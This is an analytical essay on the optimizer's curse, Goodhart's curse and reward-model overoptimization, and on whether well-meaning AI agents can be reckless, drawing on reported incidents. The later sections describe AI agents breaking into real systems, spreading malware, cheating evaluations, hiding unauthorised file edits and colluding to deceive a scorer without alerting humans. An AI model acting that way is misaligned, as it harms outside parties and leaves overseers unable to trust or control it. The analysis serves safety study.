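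| Number of answers | Chance that at least one is a worthless answer with a perfect score | Average true quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-N can decline in this way once N passes a threshold. They also showed that no selection method can entirely escape the reward model's errors. Let ε be its typical error on ordinary answers (the root of the average squared error), and let C measure how rare the best answers are. If the ideal answer is one that the language model writes once in 100 attempts, C is 100. For any method, there are cases in which the chosen answer falls short of the ideal by at least

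¼ε√C.

When ε is 0.1, as in the example, and C is 100, this is 0.25. Drawing more answers cannot remove this shortfall, but a better reward model or a language model that writes good answers more often can reduce it.

Huang and colleagues also designed a pessimistic method, related to the quantilizer, that limits how much selection can raise the probability of a rare answer. They proved that its performance does not decline as N grows. In their tests on school mathematics problems, best-of-N improved at first and then got worse, while the pessimistic method kept its gains.

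*From Curiosity to Caution* tests a different form of pessimism. It trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unusual, so the method subtracts a penalty proportional to the prediction error from the answer's score. The experiments used a language model with three billion parameters and up to 512 answers (N) per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N, then at N = 512.

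| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty helped in every case, even though the network had trained only on school mathematics. But on the two harder sets, choosing the most typical answer worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's score. This suggests that the reward model was unreliable on those problems, so the results support caution about bad estimates more than any particular way of using good ones.

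*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* distinguishes four possible curves for true quality as selection becomes stronger: a steady rise, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and an immediate fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the rise followed by a fall also appears in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a reward model.

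AI agents that improve software by trial and error also select among noisy scores. Suppose an agent writes 30 versions of a program and tests each on its own random sample of 100 tasks. If every version really solves half of all tasks, each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the highest score will be about 60%. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) identifies this as the setting Smith and Winkler described. To help the agent distinguish real improvements from lucky scores, the paper's method has it predict how each change will affect particular tasks before it sees the results.

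### The shape of the error

Whether strong selection improves results depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is *light-tailed* if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, as in a bell curve, and *heavy-tailed* if they do so more slowly. Suppose true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table compares bell-curve errors with heavy-tailed errors from a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, both with a standard deviation of 1.73.

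| Estimate | Average true value with light-tailed errors | Average true value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

Moderate estimates are more reliable in the heavy-tailed case, because most of its errors are small. But an estimate of 20 almost certainly comes from a huge error, so the agent learns almost nothing about the option from it. The same thing happened in the earlier example, where one measurement in ten was very inaccurate but looked like the rest.

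Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results for errors that are independent of true value. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and true value has no upper limit, selecting for ever higher estimates raises average true value without limit. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, the average true value of the selected options falls to that of an option picked at random, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart.

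The optimizer's curse can defeat a common safeguard. When developers train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, they usually add a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, hoping to keep its answers among those the reward model scores reliably. If one in a billion of the original model's answers scores above 1,000 because of an error, a trained model that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10, with a divergence of only 0.15. If one answer in 10¹⁸ scores above a million, giving such answers once in 100,000 attempts raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of about 0.0003. In both cases, the average score is much higher, but almost every answer is as good or bad as before.

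With a light tail, giving very high-scoring answers even occasionally requires a large divergence. If the chance of a score above 1,000 were e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, giving such answers 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 10.

Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores, but using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02 and required a divergence of about 13. Their search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and the scores are only indirect evidence about the errors.

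If errors are light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on true value, since the features that fool a reward model may also make an answer worse. Errors that average zero at every true value can still cause this kind of failure. In one of their examples, true values follow a standard bell curve, options worth between −1 and 1 have noisy estimates, and all other options have exact ones. The highest estimates then come almost entirely from the noisy group. The average true value of the selected options tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because options near the top of the noisy range need slightly smaller errors to reach a high estimate. Their point still holds, because the agent misses options worth far more.

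Limiting the range of scores prevents catastrophic Goodhart but can create a new error. For example, if a trading system's recorded losses are capped, losing more than the cap doesn't lower its score any further, so training doesn't discourage those larger losses.

### Goodhart's curse

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Arbital gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code and so made the number of lines a worse guide to their productivity. Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's curse* combines this law with the optimizer's curse. It holds that strong optimization of a proxy tends to select options whose true value the proxy overstates.

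The system need not have a hostile purpose. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, programmers train an AI system to maximize smiles because smiles usually indicate happiness. Making people happy would produce more smiles, but covering the world in microscopic smiling faces would produce far more. A search for the highest number of smiles would therefore favor the microscopic faces over making people happy.

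Yudkowsky separates the system's current estimate, the formal target that its designers told it to estimate, and what people actually value. The total error is then

estimate − value = (estimate − target) + (target − value).

A trained system's estimate can differ from the target its designers chose, and that target can differ from what people value. Learning more about the target brings the estimate closer to it but doesn't bring the target closer to what people value.

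Suppose a system chooses the plan with the highest estimated score from 1,000 plans. The plans' values to people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The system's target equals that value plus an independent error with the same standard deviation. The system's estimate of the target adds noise that shrinks as the system learns.

| Noise in the estimate | Estimate of the chosen plan | Its worth by the formal target | Its worth to people |
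|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.9 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Learning shrinks the gap between estimate and target from 5.3 to zero, but the gap between target and value grows from 1.3 to 2.3, because a system with a precise estimate of its target is better at finding plans that score higher on the target than their true value. People still gain from the learning in this example because all the errors follow bell curves. If the target had rare but enormous flaws, estimating it more accurately could leave people worse off.

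A system whose only fault is noise in its estimates is a well-meaning optimizer, and shrinkage or more evidence can correct it. A system with the wrong target is not well-meaning, even if its estimates are accurate. Once the noise is gone, its results, measured against that target, would not fall short of its forecasts on average, so comparing the two would not reveal the problem unless someone directly measured what people value.

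Both faults can occur in training with a reward model. Gao and colleagues consider a developer who periodically collects fresh human judgments and retrains the reward model. Their formula for reinforcement learning implies that this reduces the damage from unfamiliar answers, but not from ordinary noise. Retraining cannot help if the judges reward the wrong thing. In an earlier experiment they cite, people judged a robotic hand by video, and it learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

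More data can also fail to correct the estimate if little of it comes from near the option the agent will choose, as with the straight-line drug model of Bastani and colleagues.

One proposed remedy is to make the system treat its target as an uncertain estimate of what people value. Yudkowsky agrees that designers should want this, but argues that they would have to define how the system should learn about people's values, and that this definition would become the new formal target, as in his heroin example. His argument shows that no definition is automatically safe from strong optimization, but not how large the remaining error would be or whether a limited search would find it.

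### What AI agents expect of themselves

AI agents can also estimate their own chances of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models of the time on 100 difficult programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro test. Another agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work.

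| Model | Predicted success three-quarters of the way through | Predicted success after the work | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The agents could barely tell good work from bad. GPT's later estimate was higher for a successful piece of work than for a failed one only 58% of the time, and Gemini's only 51%, while guessing would give 50%. The agents usually became less confident as they worked, but by about the same amount whether or not they went on to succeed. Claude was underconfident three-quarters of the way through, so the agents were not always overconfident.

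Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced the overconfidence. For GPT, however, this lowered the estimates for successes and failures about equally, so a simple statistical adjustment would have done as well or better. Taking the lower of the estimates from before and after the work also helped, much as taking the lower of two value estimates does in clipped double Q-learning.

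Other studies from 2026 had similar results. *BAGEN* (2026) tested how well agents predicted how much of a budget they still needed to finish a task. In all 20 combinations of model and task environment, they underestimated more often than they overestimated, and weaker models tended to be more optimistic. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent on a machine-learning project that said its system was in a "strong state" when the system's average score was about 17, against 3,395 for the existing method. The agent made optimistic statements after changing the code, not after testing whether the changes had worked. This shows a failure to check, but only in one project, and the agent might have been as optimistic about any method it was given.

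The optimizer's curse predicts that an agent's estimates will be especially inflated for the options it selects. These agents were overconfident about tasks researchers assigned to them, so none of this is evidence of the curse. In the programming study, an agent may have considered several fixes and kept the one that looked best, which could explain part of its confidence in the finished work. But choosing among fixes cannot explain the overconfidence before any fix existed, when Gemini's estimates averaged 99%.

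The study by Kaddour and colleagues comes closest to testing selection when it compares agents' estimates for their own model's work with their estimates for another model's. GPT rated its own work 23 percentage points higher, while Gemini rated GPT's work 19 points higher than its own. These differences measure favouritism toward a source rather than the effect of selection, because neither agent had picked the work from a set of alternatives for having the highest estimate.

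A search found no study that directly tests whether AI agents are more overconfident about plans they selected, though one may exist. In a simple test, an agent could write five plans for each task and estimate each plan's chance of success, and researchers could then carry out both the plan it rated highest and one picked at random. Suppose every plan has a 30% chance of success, and the agent's estimates average 60%, with independent, normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 10 points. Its estimate for a random plan would be 30 points too high on average because of general overconfidence. Its estimate for the highest-rated plan would be about 42 points too high on average, and the extra 12 points would come from selection.

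Comparing plans for the same task matters because an agent's confidence also reflects how hard it thinks the task is. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines an agent's confidence at each step of a task as the probability that the whole attempt will succeed. It similarly distinguishes foresight from merely recognising which tasks are difficult or how far the attempt has progressed. An agent could do well on a score that pools all tasks and still be unable to tell which of its own plans will fail.

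## Whether recklessness can arise without a defect in motivation

Selection can make an honest agent overconfident about the option it picks. It takes a longer argument to conclude that a well-meaning agent can be reckless:

1. The agent aims at the true value it ought to serve.
2. Its estimates of that value are unbiased but noisy.
3. It acts on the highest estimate without correcting it.
4. It therefore takes risks that it would decline if it corrected its estimates.
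5. Taking such risks is reckless.
6. So an agent can be reckless without any defect in its motives.

A critic can deny that taking such risks is always reckless, that a competent agent would leave its estimates uncorrected, or that an agent that leaves them uncorrected has good motives.

### How an honest agent misjudges a risk

In an earlier example, most of the available actions did harm. Their true values had a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so shrinkage lowered an estimate of +1 with noise of 1 to −0.6. An agent that allows for the noise but not for how rare good actions are will think an action with this estimate has a 16% chance of doing harm, when the real chance is 91%.

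With thirty such actions to choose from, the agent almost always finds one with a positive estimate. Its highest estimate averages about 1.3, but the action it takes is worth −0.54 on average. If it corrected its estimates, it would almost always do nothing.

Uncorrected estimates don't always lead to excessive risk. Correcting them sometimes leaves the choice unchanged, and can make an agent bolder. If actions of some kind are worth +1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates have noise with a standard deviation of 1, an action estimated at −0.5 has a corrected value of +0.25, so an agent that relied on the raw estimate would be too timid. The argument therefore applies only where selection makes a harmful option look good enough to act on, to scale up or to leave unchecked.

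Real estimates are often biased as well as noisy, as Gemini's forecasts of its own success were. If an agent's method is biased upward for innocent reasons, the agent may take excessive risks even without the optimizer's curse. The curse would then be a less important explanation, but the agent would still be acting dangerously without a bad motive.

### Recklessness and negligence

Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for US states, defines four mental states. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks them from most to least blameworthy: acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. *The Essence of Culpability* explains that a person causes a harm knowingly if he is practically certain that his conduct will cause it.

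Someone acts recklessly if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. He acts negligently if he should be aware of such a risk but isn't.

The agent in the example believes the chance of harm is 16%, and it may reasonably think the expected benefit justifies that risk. It doesn't know the chance is actually 91%, so it can't consciously disregard the higher risk. An agent unaware of the curse is therefore at most negligent in the strict sense. Whether it is negligent depends on whether it should have known better. A company that has audited hundreds of its own forecasts has less of an excuse than someone making this kind of decision for the first time.

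The harder case is an agent that is right about the danger but overestimates the benefit. Suppose a doctor knows that a drug kills 4% of the patients who take it. She chose it because it did best out of twenty candidates in early trials, which suggested that it saves 10%. Selecting the best result inflated that estimate, and the true figure is 3%. She consciously accepts a 4% risk of killing each patient, and the true benefit doesn't justify it. If the law judged her by the true benefit, she would be reckless in the strict sense even though she wanted only to help.

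If the law judges her by the benefit she reasonably expected, she is at most negligent. This second interpretation fits the Code better. The Code refers to the circumstances known to the person, and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Code's Reporter as saying that even a substantial risk need not be reckless if it serves a proper purpose. His example is a surgeon who performs a probably fatal operation, reasonably believing that the patient has no safer chance. The doctor's defence therefore depends on whether she reasonably trusted the best of twenty results without correcting it.

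AI developers often use the word more loosely. In the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026), a report on one of its AI models, Anthropic calls conduct reckless when a model appears to ignore explicit or common-sense safety constraints. Anthropic generally does not use the word to imply anything about the model's internal reasoning or its assessment of the risk. In this sense, an agent that unknowingly runs a 91% risk of harm can be reckless. The argument then succeeds, but its conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the agent may never have noticed the danger.

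### Whether a competent agent would correct its estimates

The forum essay *Breaking the Optimizer's Curse* objects that a highly capable AI system would not optimize naively. A naive optimizer treats the world like a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and plays whichever looks best. The essay argues that predicting an advanced system's behaviour with this model is like predicting a human scientist's behaviour with a model of insects. On this view, an agent that is subject to the curse is simply a poor reasoner.

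The objection is partly right. Bayesian shrinkage removes the optimizer's curse for an agent with the right prior and noise model, so optimization does not inevitably make agents reckless. But failing to correct for the curse is a failure of competence, not motive, so the objection does not refute the claim that some reckless agents mean well.

A limited agent may also lack a prior it can trust, because it has no records of similar choices or no time to work through them. A wide search also tends to find the options for which the agent's correction is most wrong. A fairly competent agent can therefore still overrate its choices.

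This reply has limits too, because an agent often needs less than a full prior. In the earlier choice between an uncertain intervention estimated at 1,000 and a safe alternative worth 100, the intervention's corrected value is above 100 only if the standard deviation of true values is more than about 167. The agent only needs to know whether the standard deviation is above that threshold. If it can't judge that, it still knows that selection tends to inflate its top estimate, and it can take the safe alternative, use a lower bound or ask someone.

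### Intentions and mistakes

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. In his example, a system buys apples because it thinks the person wants them, when the person actually prefers oranges. The system has made a mistake but is still aligned. Christiano allows that an aligned system can make moral and psychological errors as well as factual ones.

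Under this definition, called *intent alignment*, a system that sincerely pursues a person's goals is aligned even if it is subject to the optimizer's curse. Christiano accepts that its mistakes could be catastrophic. He separates the problem of mistakes from the problem of intentions because they may need different solutions, and because he hopes that systems will make fewer mistakes as they become more competent. He considers the problem of intentions more urgent.

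Critics reply that good intentions are then compatible with sophisticated plans that would be disastrous for the user. Defenders of the definition agree that this is possible but would find it surprising, especially in a system trained to accept correction. The optimizer's curse gives the critics some support. A more capable system usually makes better estimates, but it may also search more widely. In the earlier example with rare measurement flaws, the agent did worse with 10,000 options than with ten. Greater competence would help most if the system's knowledge of its own errors improved as fast as its search widened.

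An aligned system should also try to do what the person wants when learning their preferences, and the same applies to risk. If the person would want the system to check before a dangerous step and it makes no attempt to, it may not be trying to do what they want, or it may not have realised that a check was necessary. Whether a missing check counts against the system's intentions therefore depends on what it knew.

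Intent alignment also concerns only the person the system serves. A system that breaks into a stranger's computer because its user wants it to may be aligned with the user, but it is not a well-meaning optimizer as defined here if the standard it ought to serve includes the stranger's interests.

### Three agents that act on raw estimates

An agent that has never heard of the optimizer's curse can be entirely well-meaning. It doesn't know that the plan it rates highest is probably worse than it looks, so overestimating that plan doesn't by itself show indifference to the consequences. The agent may still be negligent if it has seen many of its chosen plans fall short and never asked why.

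An agent may know about the curse but be unable to calculate the right correction. If it has to choose between two treatments for a patient who will otherwise die, picking the one with the higher estimate may be the best it can do, and the gamble is justified, like the surgeon's. If it could safely wait but acts anyway, it accepts the danger knowing that its estimate is probably inflated by an unknown amount. That decision may be reckless in the strict sense if the possible harm is large and the benefit of acting now is small, and the agent's inability to calculate the correction doesn't excuse its failure to wait.

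Finally, suppose an agent knows about the curse, could correct its estimates cheaply, and doesn't. Is it still well-meaning?

One answer is that recklessness always involves a defect in motivation, because someone who cares about a result also cares about easy ways to avoid ruining it. In the example with thirty actions, correcting the estimates would avoid an average loss of 0.54. Suppose the correction takes effort that the agent values at 0.01. If the agent knows both figures and still doesn't make the correction, it acts as if a unit of harm mattered less than a fiftieth as much as a unit of its own effort. It may not want the harm, but it gives the harm far too little weight, which is a defect in motivation.

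The other answer is that an agent can know about a problem and still not remember it at the right moment. A doctor may explain regression to the mean in a lecture and forget it when she reads a promising trial. An AI system might describe the optimizer's curse correctly when asked but never correct for it in its own plans. If such an agent would gladly make the correction once reminded, its aims are sound and the fault is in its habits of reasoning.

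Each answer can be right about some agents, and a reminder helps show which one applies. An agent that corrects its estimates when someone points out the problem was probably forgetful. An agent that understands the reminder but ignores it without good reason is much harder to call well-meaning. It also best fits the strict definition of recklessness, since it consciously disregards a risk it could easily reduce. Recklessness without a motivational defect is therefore easy to imagine in the loose sense but much rarer in the strict sense.

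### How selection can produce a bad motive

The argument assumes that the agent's aim is already right. But in a trained AI system, selection on a noisy or flawed score may determine the aim itself.

Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a system and keeps the one with the highest score on a set of tasks. All the versions are equally skilled, and luck gives their scores a standard deviation of 1. But two of them tend to cheat, which raises their average score by 2. One of those two will get the highest score about 53% of the time, although they are only 2% of the candidates. The developer means well and only trusts the score too much, but the selected system may be motivated more by scores than by honest work.

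This is a case of Goodhart's curse in training. It differs from the honest analyst's position because the scores for cheating are biased, not just noisy. Real training usually adjusts one system many times instead of choosing from a finished list, but it can also favour cheating by strengthening whatever earned a high score.

Such a history would make the argument false for the trained system even if it were true of the developer, but the history is hard to reconstruct. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has called on investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct they find. METR expects a full investigation of this kind to take weeks or months.

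### Observations that would separate the explanations

Researchers can test for selection and for bad motives without relying on what an agent says about itself. Several comparisons would help:

| Comparison | If selection alone causes the error | If a bad motive causes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Plans the agent chose and plans someone assigned to it | It overrates only the chosen plans on average | It may also overrate assigned plans that serve its goals |
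| Few options and many, or precise estimates and noisy ones | The error grows with the number of options and the noise | The error need not change |
| Estimates before and after the agent sees its own record | It lowers its estimates for chosen plans | It may make excuses or ignore the record |
| Cheap checks, with and without a reminder | It uses them once it understands why they matter | It may avoid them or explain away the results |
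| Harm to itself or its user and equal harm to strangers | It estimates both in the same way | It may underestimate or ignore harm to strangers |

A third possibility is general overconfidence, which the AI agents in the programming study showed. It would also inflate estimates for assigned plans, even when the agent had no stake in them.

Selection can make an impartial agent look selfish, so the test of whose interests the errors favour needs care. Suppose an agent separately estimates each plan's benefit to its user and harm to others, then picks the plan whose estimated benefit most exceeds its estimated harm. That plan may rank first because the agent overestimated the benefit or underestimated the harm. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average overestimate of the chosen plan's net benefit divides between benefit and harm in proportion to the variances of their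 errors.

For example, suppose ten plans are equally good, and the agent's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1 for benefit and 2 for harm. The agent overrates its chosen plan by 3.44 on average, of which 0.69 comes from overestimating the benefit and 2.75 from underestimating the harm. The agent gives benefit and harm equal weight, and the difference arises because harm to strangers is harder for it to measure. To show partiality, researchers would need to find that the agent also underestimates harm in plans it didn't choose, or that it estimates an identical harm differently depending on who suffers it.

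A system might behave well because it knows that researchers are testing it, so passing these tests would not prove that its motives are sound in every situation. The tests are more informative when the system doesn't know which comparison researchers are making.

### Reckless shortcuts in Anthropic's models

Anthropic wrote in a 2026 risk report that Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned released model so far but sometimes took concerning actions to get past obstacles. The system card describes several incidents with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation, and it ended similar evaluations for every user despite warnings to be careful. In another, it published internal technical material that the user had wanted to keep private.

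In both cases, the model seems not to have checked how far the effects of its action would reach. Its conduct could also reflect too little concern for other users. Neither case includes the model's estimates for several alternatives, so there is no way to tell whether selection inflated its estimate of the plan's value. The evidence suggests that the conduct was reckless in the loose sense, but does not clearly show whether motive or misestimation caused it.

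Other incidents point more strongly to motive. One earlier version obtained the exact answer to a question by a prohibited method, then reasoned that its final answer should not be suspiciously accurate. Another hid changes it had made to files it had no permission to edit. Noise in an estimate doesn't explain why an agent would conceal what it had done. Anthropic also found features associated with concealment in the model's internal activity. Such behaviour occurred in less than 0.001% of interactions, and Anthropic found no clear cases in the final version.

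According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card, Anthropic was fairly confident that the models were trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means rather than pursuing hidden goals. But a model without hidden goals can still have a defect in motivation if it gives too little weight to what the user cares about beyond the task.

The summary also gives the failure rates on a test of destructive actions: 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for the final Mythos Preview. Anthropic had clearly reduced the behaviour, but the figures don't show whether the newer model had better judgment or cared more about the damage.

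In its June 2026 system card for the later models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive. Ignorance of the rules is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the analysis doesn't show that the model knew how likely serious harm was, which strict recklessness also requires.

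### Attacks on real systems during tests

Anthropic (2026) later examined four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

In July, Anthropic called the three incidents it then knew of closer to operational failures, because the models often said they thought the targets were simulated. It later withdrew this interpretation, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. After further tests, it identified two faults in the models, which were biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, and recklessness, or continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm.

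Of the four incidents, the one with Claude Mythos 5 is the strongest evidence of a bad motive. The model uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials that one of those systems leaked to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation.

Anthropic tested this claim by returning to points in the transcript, adding evidence that the environment was real, and letting the model continue. The added evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. At several points in the original run, it had responded to signs of a real system by noting that its next step would work either way. Its belief about the environment seems to have made little difference to its actions, which suggests that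 it was indifferent to the risk and did not just misjudge it.

Anthropic also showed the same evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. This suggests that the model's involvement in the task had biased its reading of the evidence, much as entrepreneurs read neutral facts as support for the decision they favoured.

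The original model had a reason to expect a simulation, which makes the comparison less decisive. Suppose its instructions justified only a 1% probability that the environment was real, and each new clue was three times as likely in a real environment as in a simulated one. After one clue, the probability should rise to only 3%, but after five independent clues it should be 71%, and after ten over 99%. A model that judged each clue separately against the original 1% would never conclude that the environment was real. A model could make this serious reasoning error without any desire to continue the attack, but the error wouldn't explain why stronger evidence of possible harm had so little effect on the original model's actions.

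Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it had permission to attack because the company was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was not authorised, the model went ahead much less often. This suggests that it had misjudged whether it had permission, and that it cared at least somewhat about having it. But it almost never questioned its assumption on its own, so its conduct resembles negligence about authorisation.

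An internal research model spent considerable time testing whether the internet was real but misread the results. When it finally realised its mistake, it stopped. That seems like good evidence of concern for real-world harm, but when Anthropic reran parts of the episode, the model usually continued the attack. The decision to stop may have been luck. (Anthropic had not yet studied the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in the same depth.)

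Anthropic could not find a single cause in the models' training. It found examples of biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more frequent as training progressed, which is some evidence that the rewards did not directly encourage it. Adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning.

Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took harmful actions only after saying, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation, so the test reveals less about how much they would care if the harm were real.

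None of these experiments compared chosen plans with assigned ones or varied the number of options, so they don't show whether the optimizer's curse contributed. Anthropic was also judging its own products, and had agreed to let METR investigate independently.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during another cybersecurity evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and the research organisation Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

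Each agent had to break into a target program by a specified method and retrieve a secret code. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible, and many agents that started looking for ways to cheat had unknowingly received one of these. Within hours, agents had found another way to work out the codes. But they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject any code obtained by the wrong method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to deceive this scorer.

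The scorer did not make the check the agents feared, so they could have received full marks just by submitting the codes. They badly misjudged what the attack would gain, and that error was an important part of the cause. But they were already trying to pass the test by cheating, so this was not an honest mistake by well-meaning agents. A correct belief about the scorer would have removed their reason to attack Hugging Face without making them less willing to cheat.

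The optimizer's curse is also a poor explanation for the attack. Wijk and colleagues used AI systems to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The systems classed 97 as interested in information about the scorer or access to it, and 44 as exploring opportunistically. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and only hoped to find something useful. Testing for the optimizer's curse would require a record of agents comparing numerical estimates for several plans and choosing the highest, and no such record exists.

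The unilateralist's curse doesn't fit the whole incident well either, because most of the agents did not hold back. A few agents made the discoveries that made the attack possible, but over 90% of the agents active on the board when it began soon joined in.

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their tasks. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. But ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. In the *Model Penal Code*'s terms, agents that knew the attack was out of scope and continued resemble people who knowingly enter without permission, which is worse than being reckless about whether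 they have permission.

The agents could weigh risks and learn from failure when their own tasks were at stake, which makes general incompetence a weaker explanation. One agent considered a risky trick for learning about the scorer. It put the risk of ruining its own task at more than 10%, judged that the trick would help in fewer than 5% of cases, and dropped the plan. After another agent apparently disabled itself in an experiment, the rest became more careful about similar experiments. The agents seldom showed the same care about harm to Hugging Face.

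Some agents, though, knowingly sacrificed their own chance of success to gather information for the others, so their motives weren't simply selfish. This suggests that they valued the group's success at cheating and gave much less weight to the interests of outsiders or to what OpenAI wanted. One researcher noted that their training had sometimes included collaboration with other agents. That might explain why they followed one another's requests, but the investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

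The evidence about the agents' reasoning has important limits. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and these agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The analysing agents made errors and sometimes uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent they were studying. Wijk and colleagues did not carefully check the classification of motives. The finding that agents knew the attack was out of scope is better supported, because it also rests on direct quotations from several transcripts.
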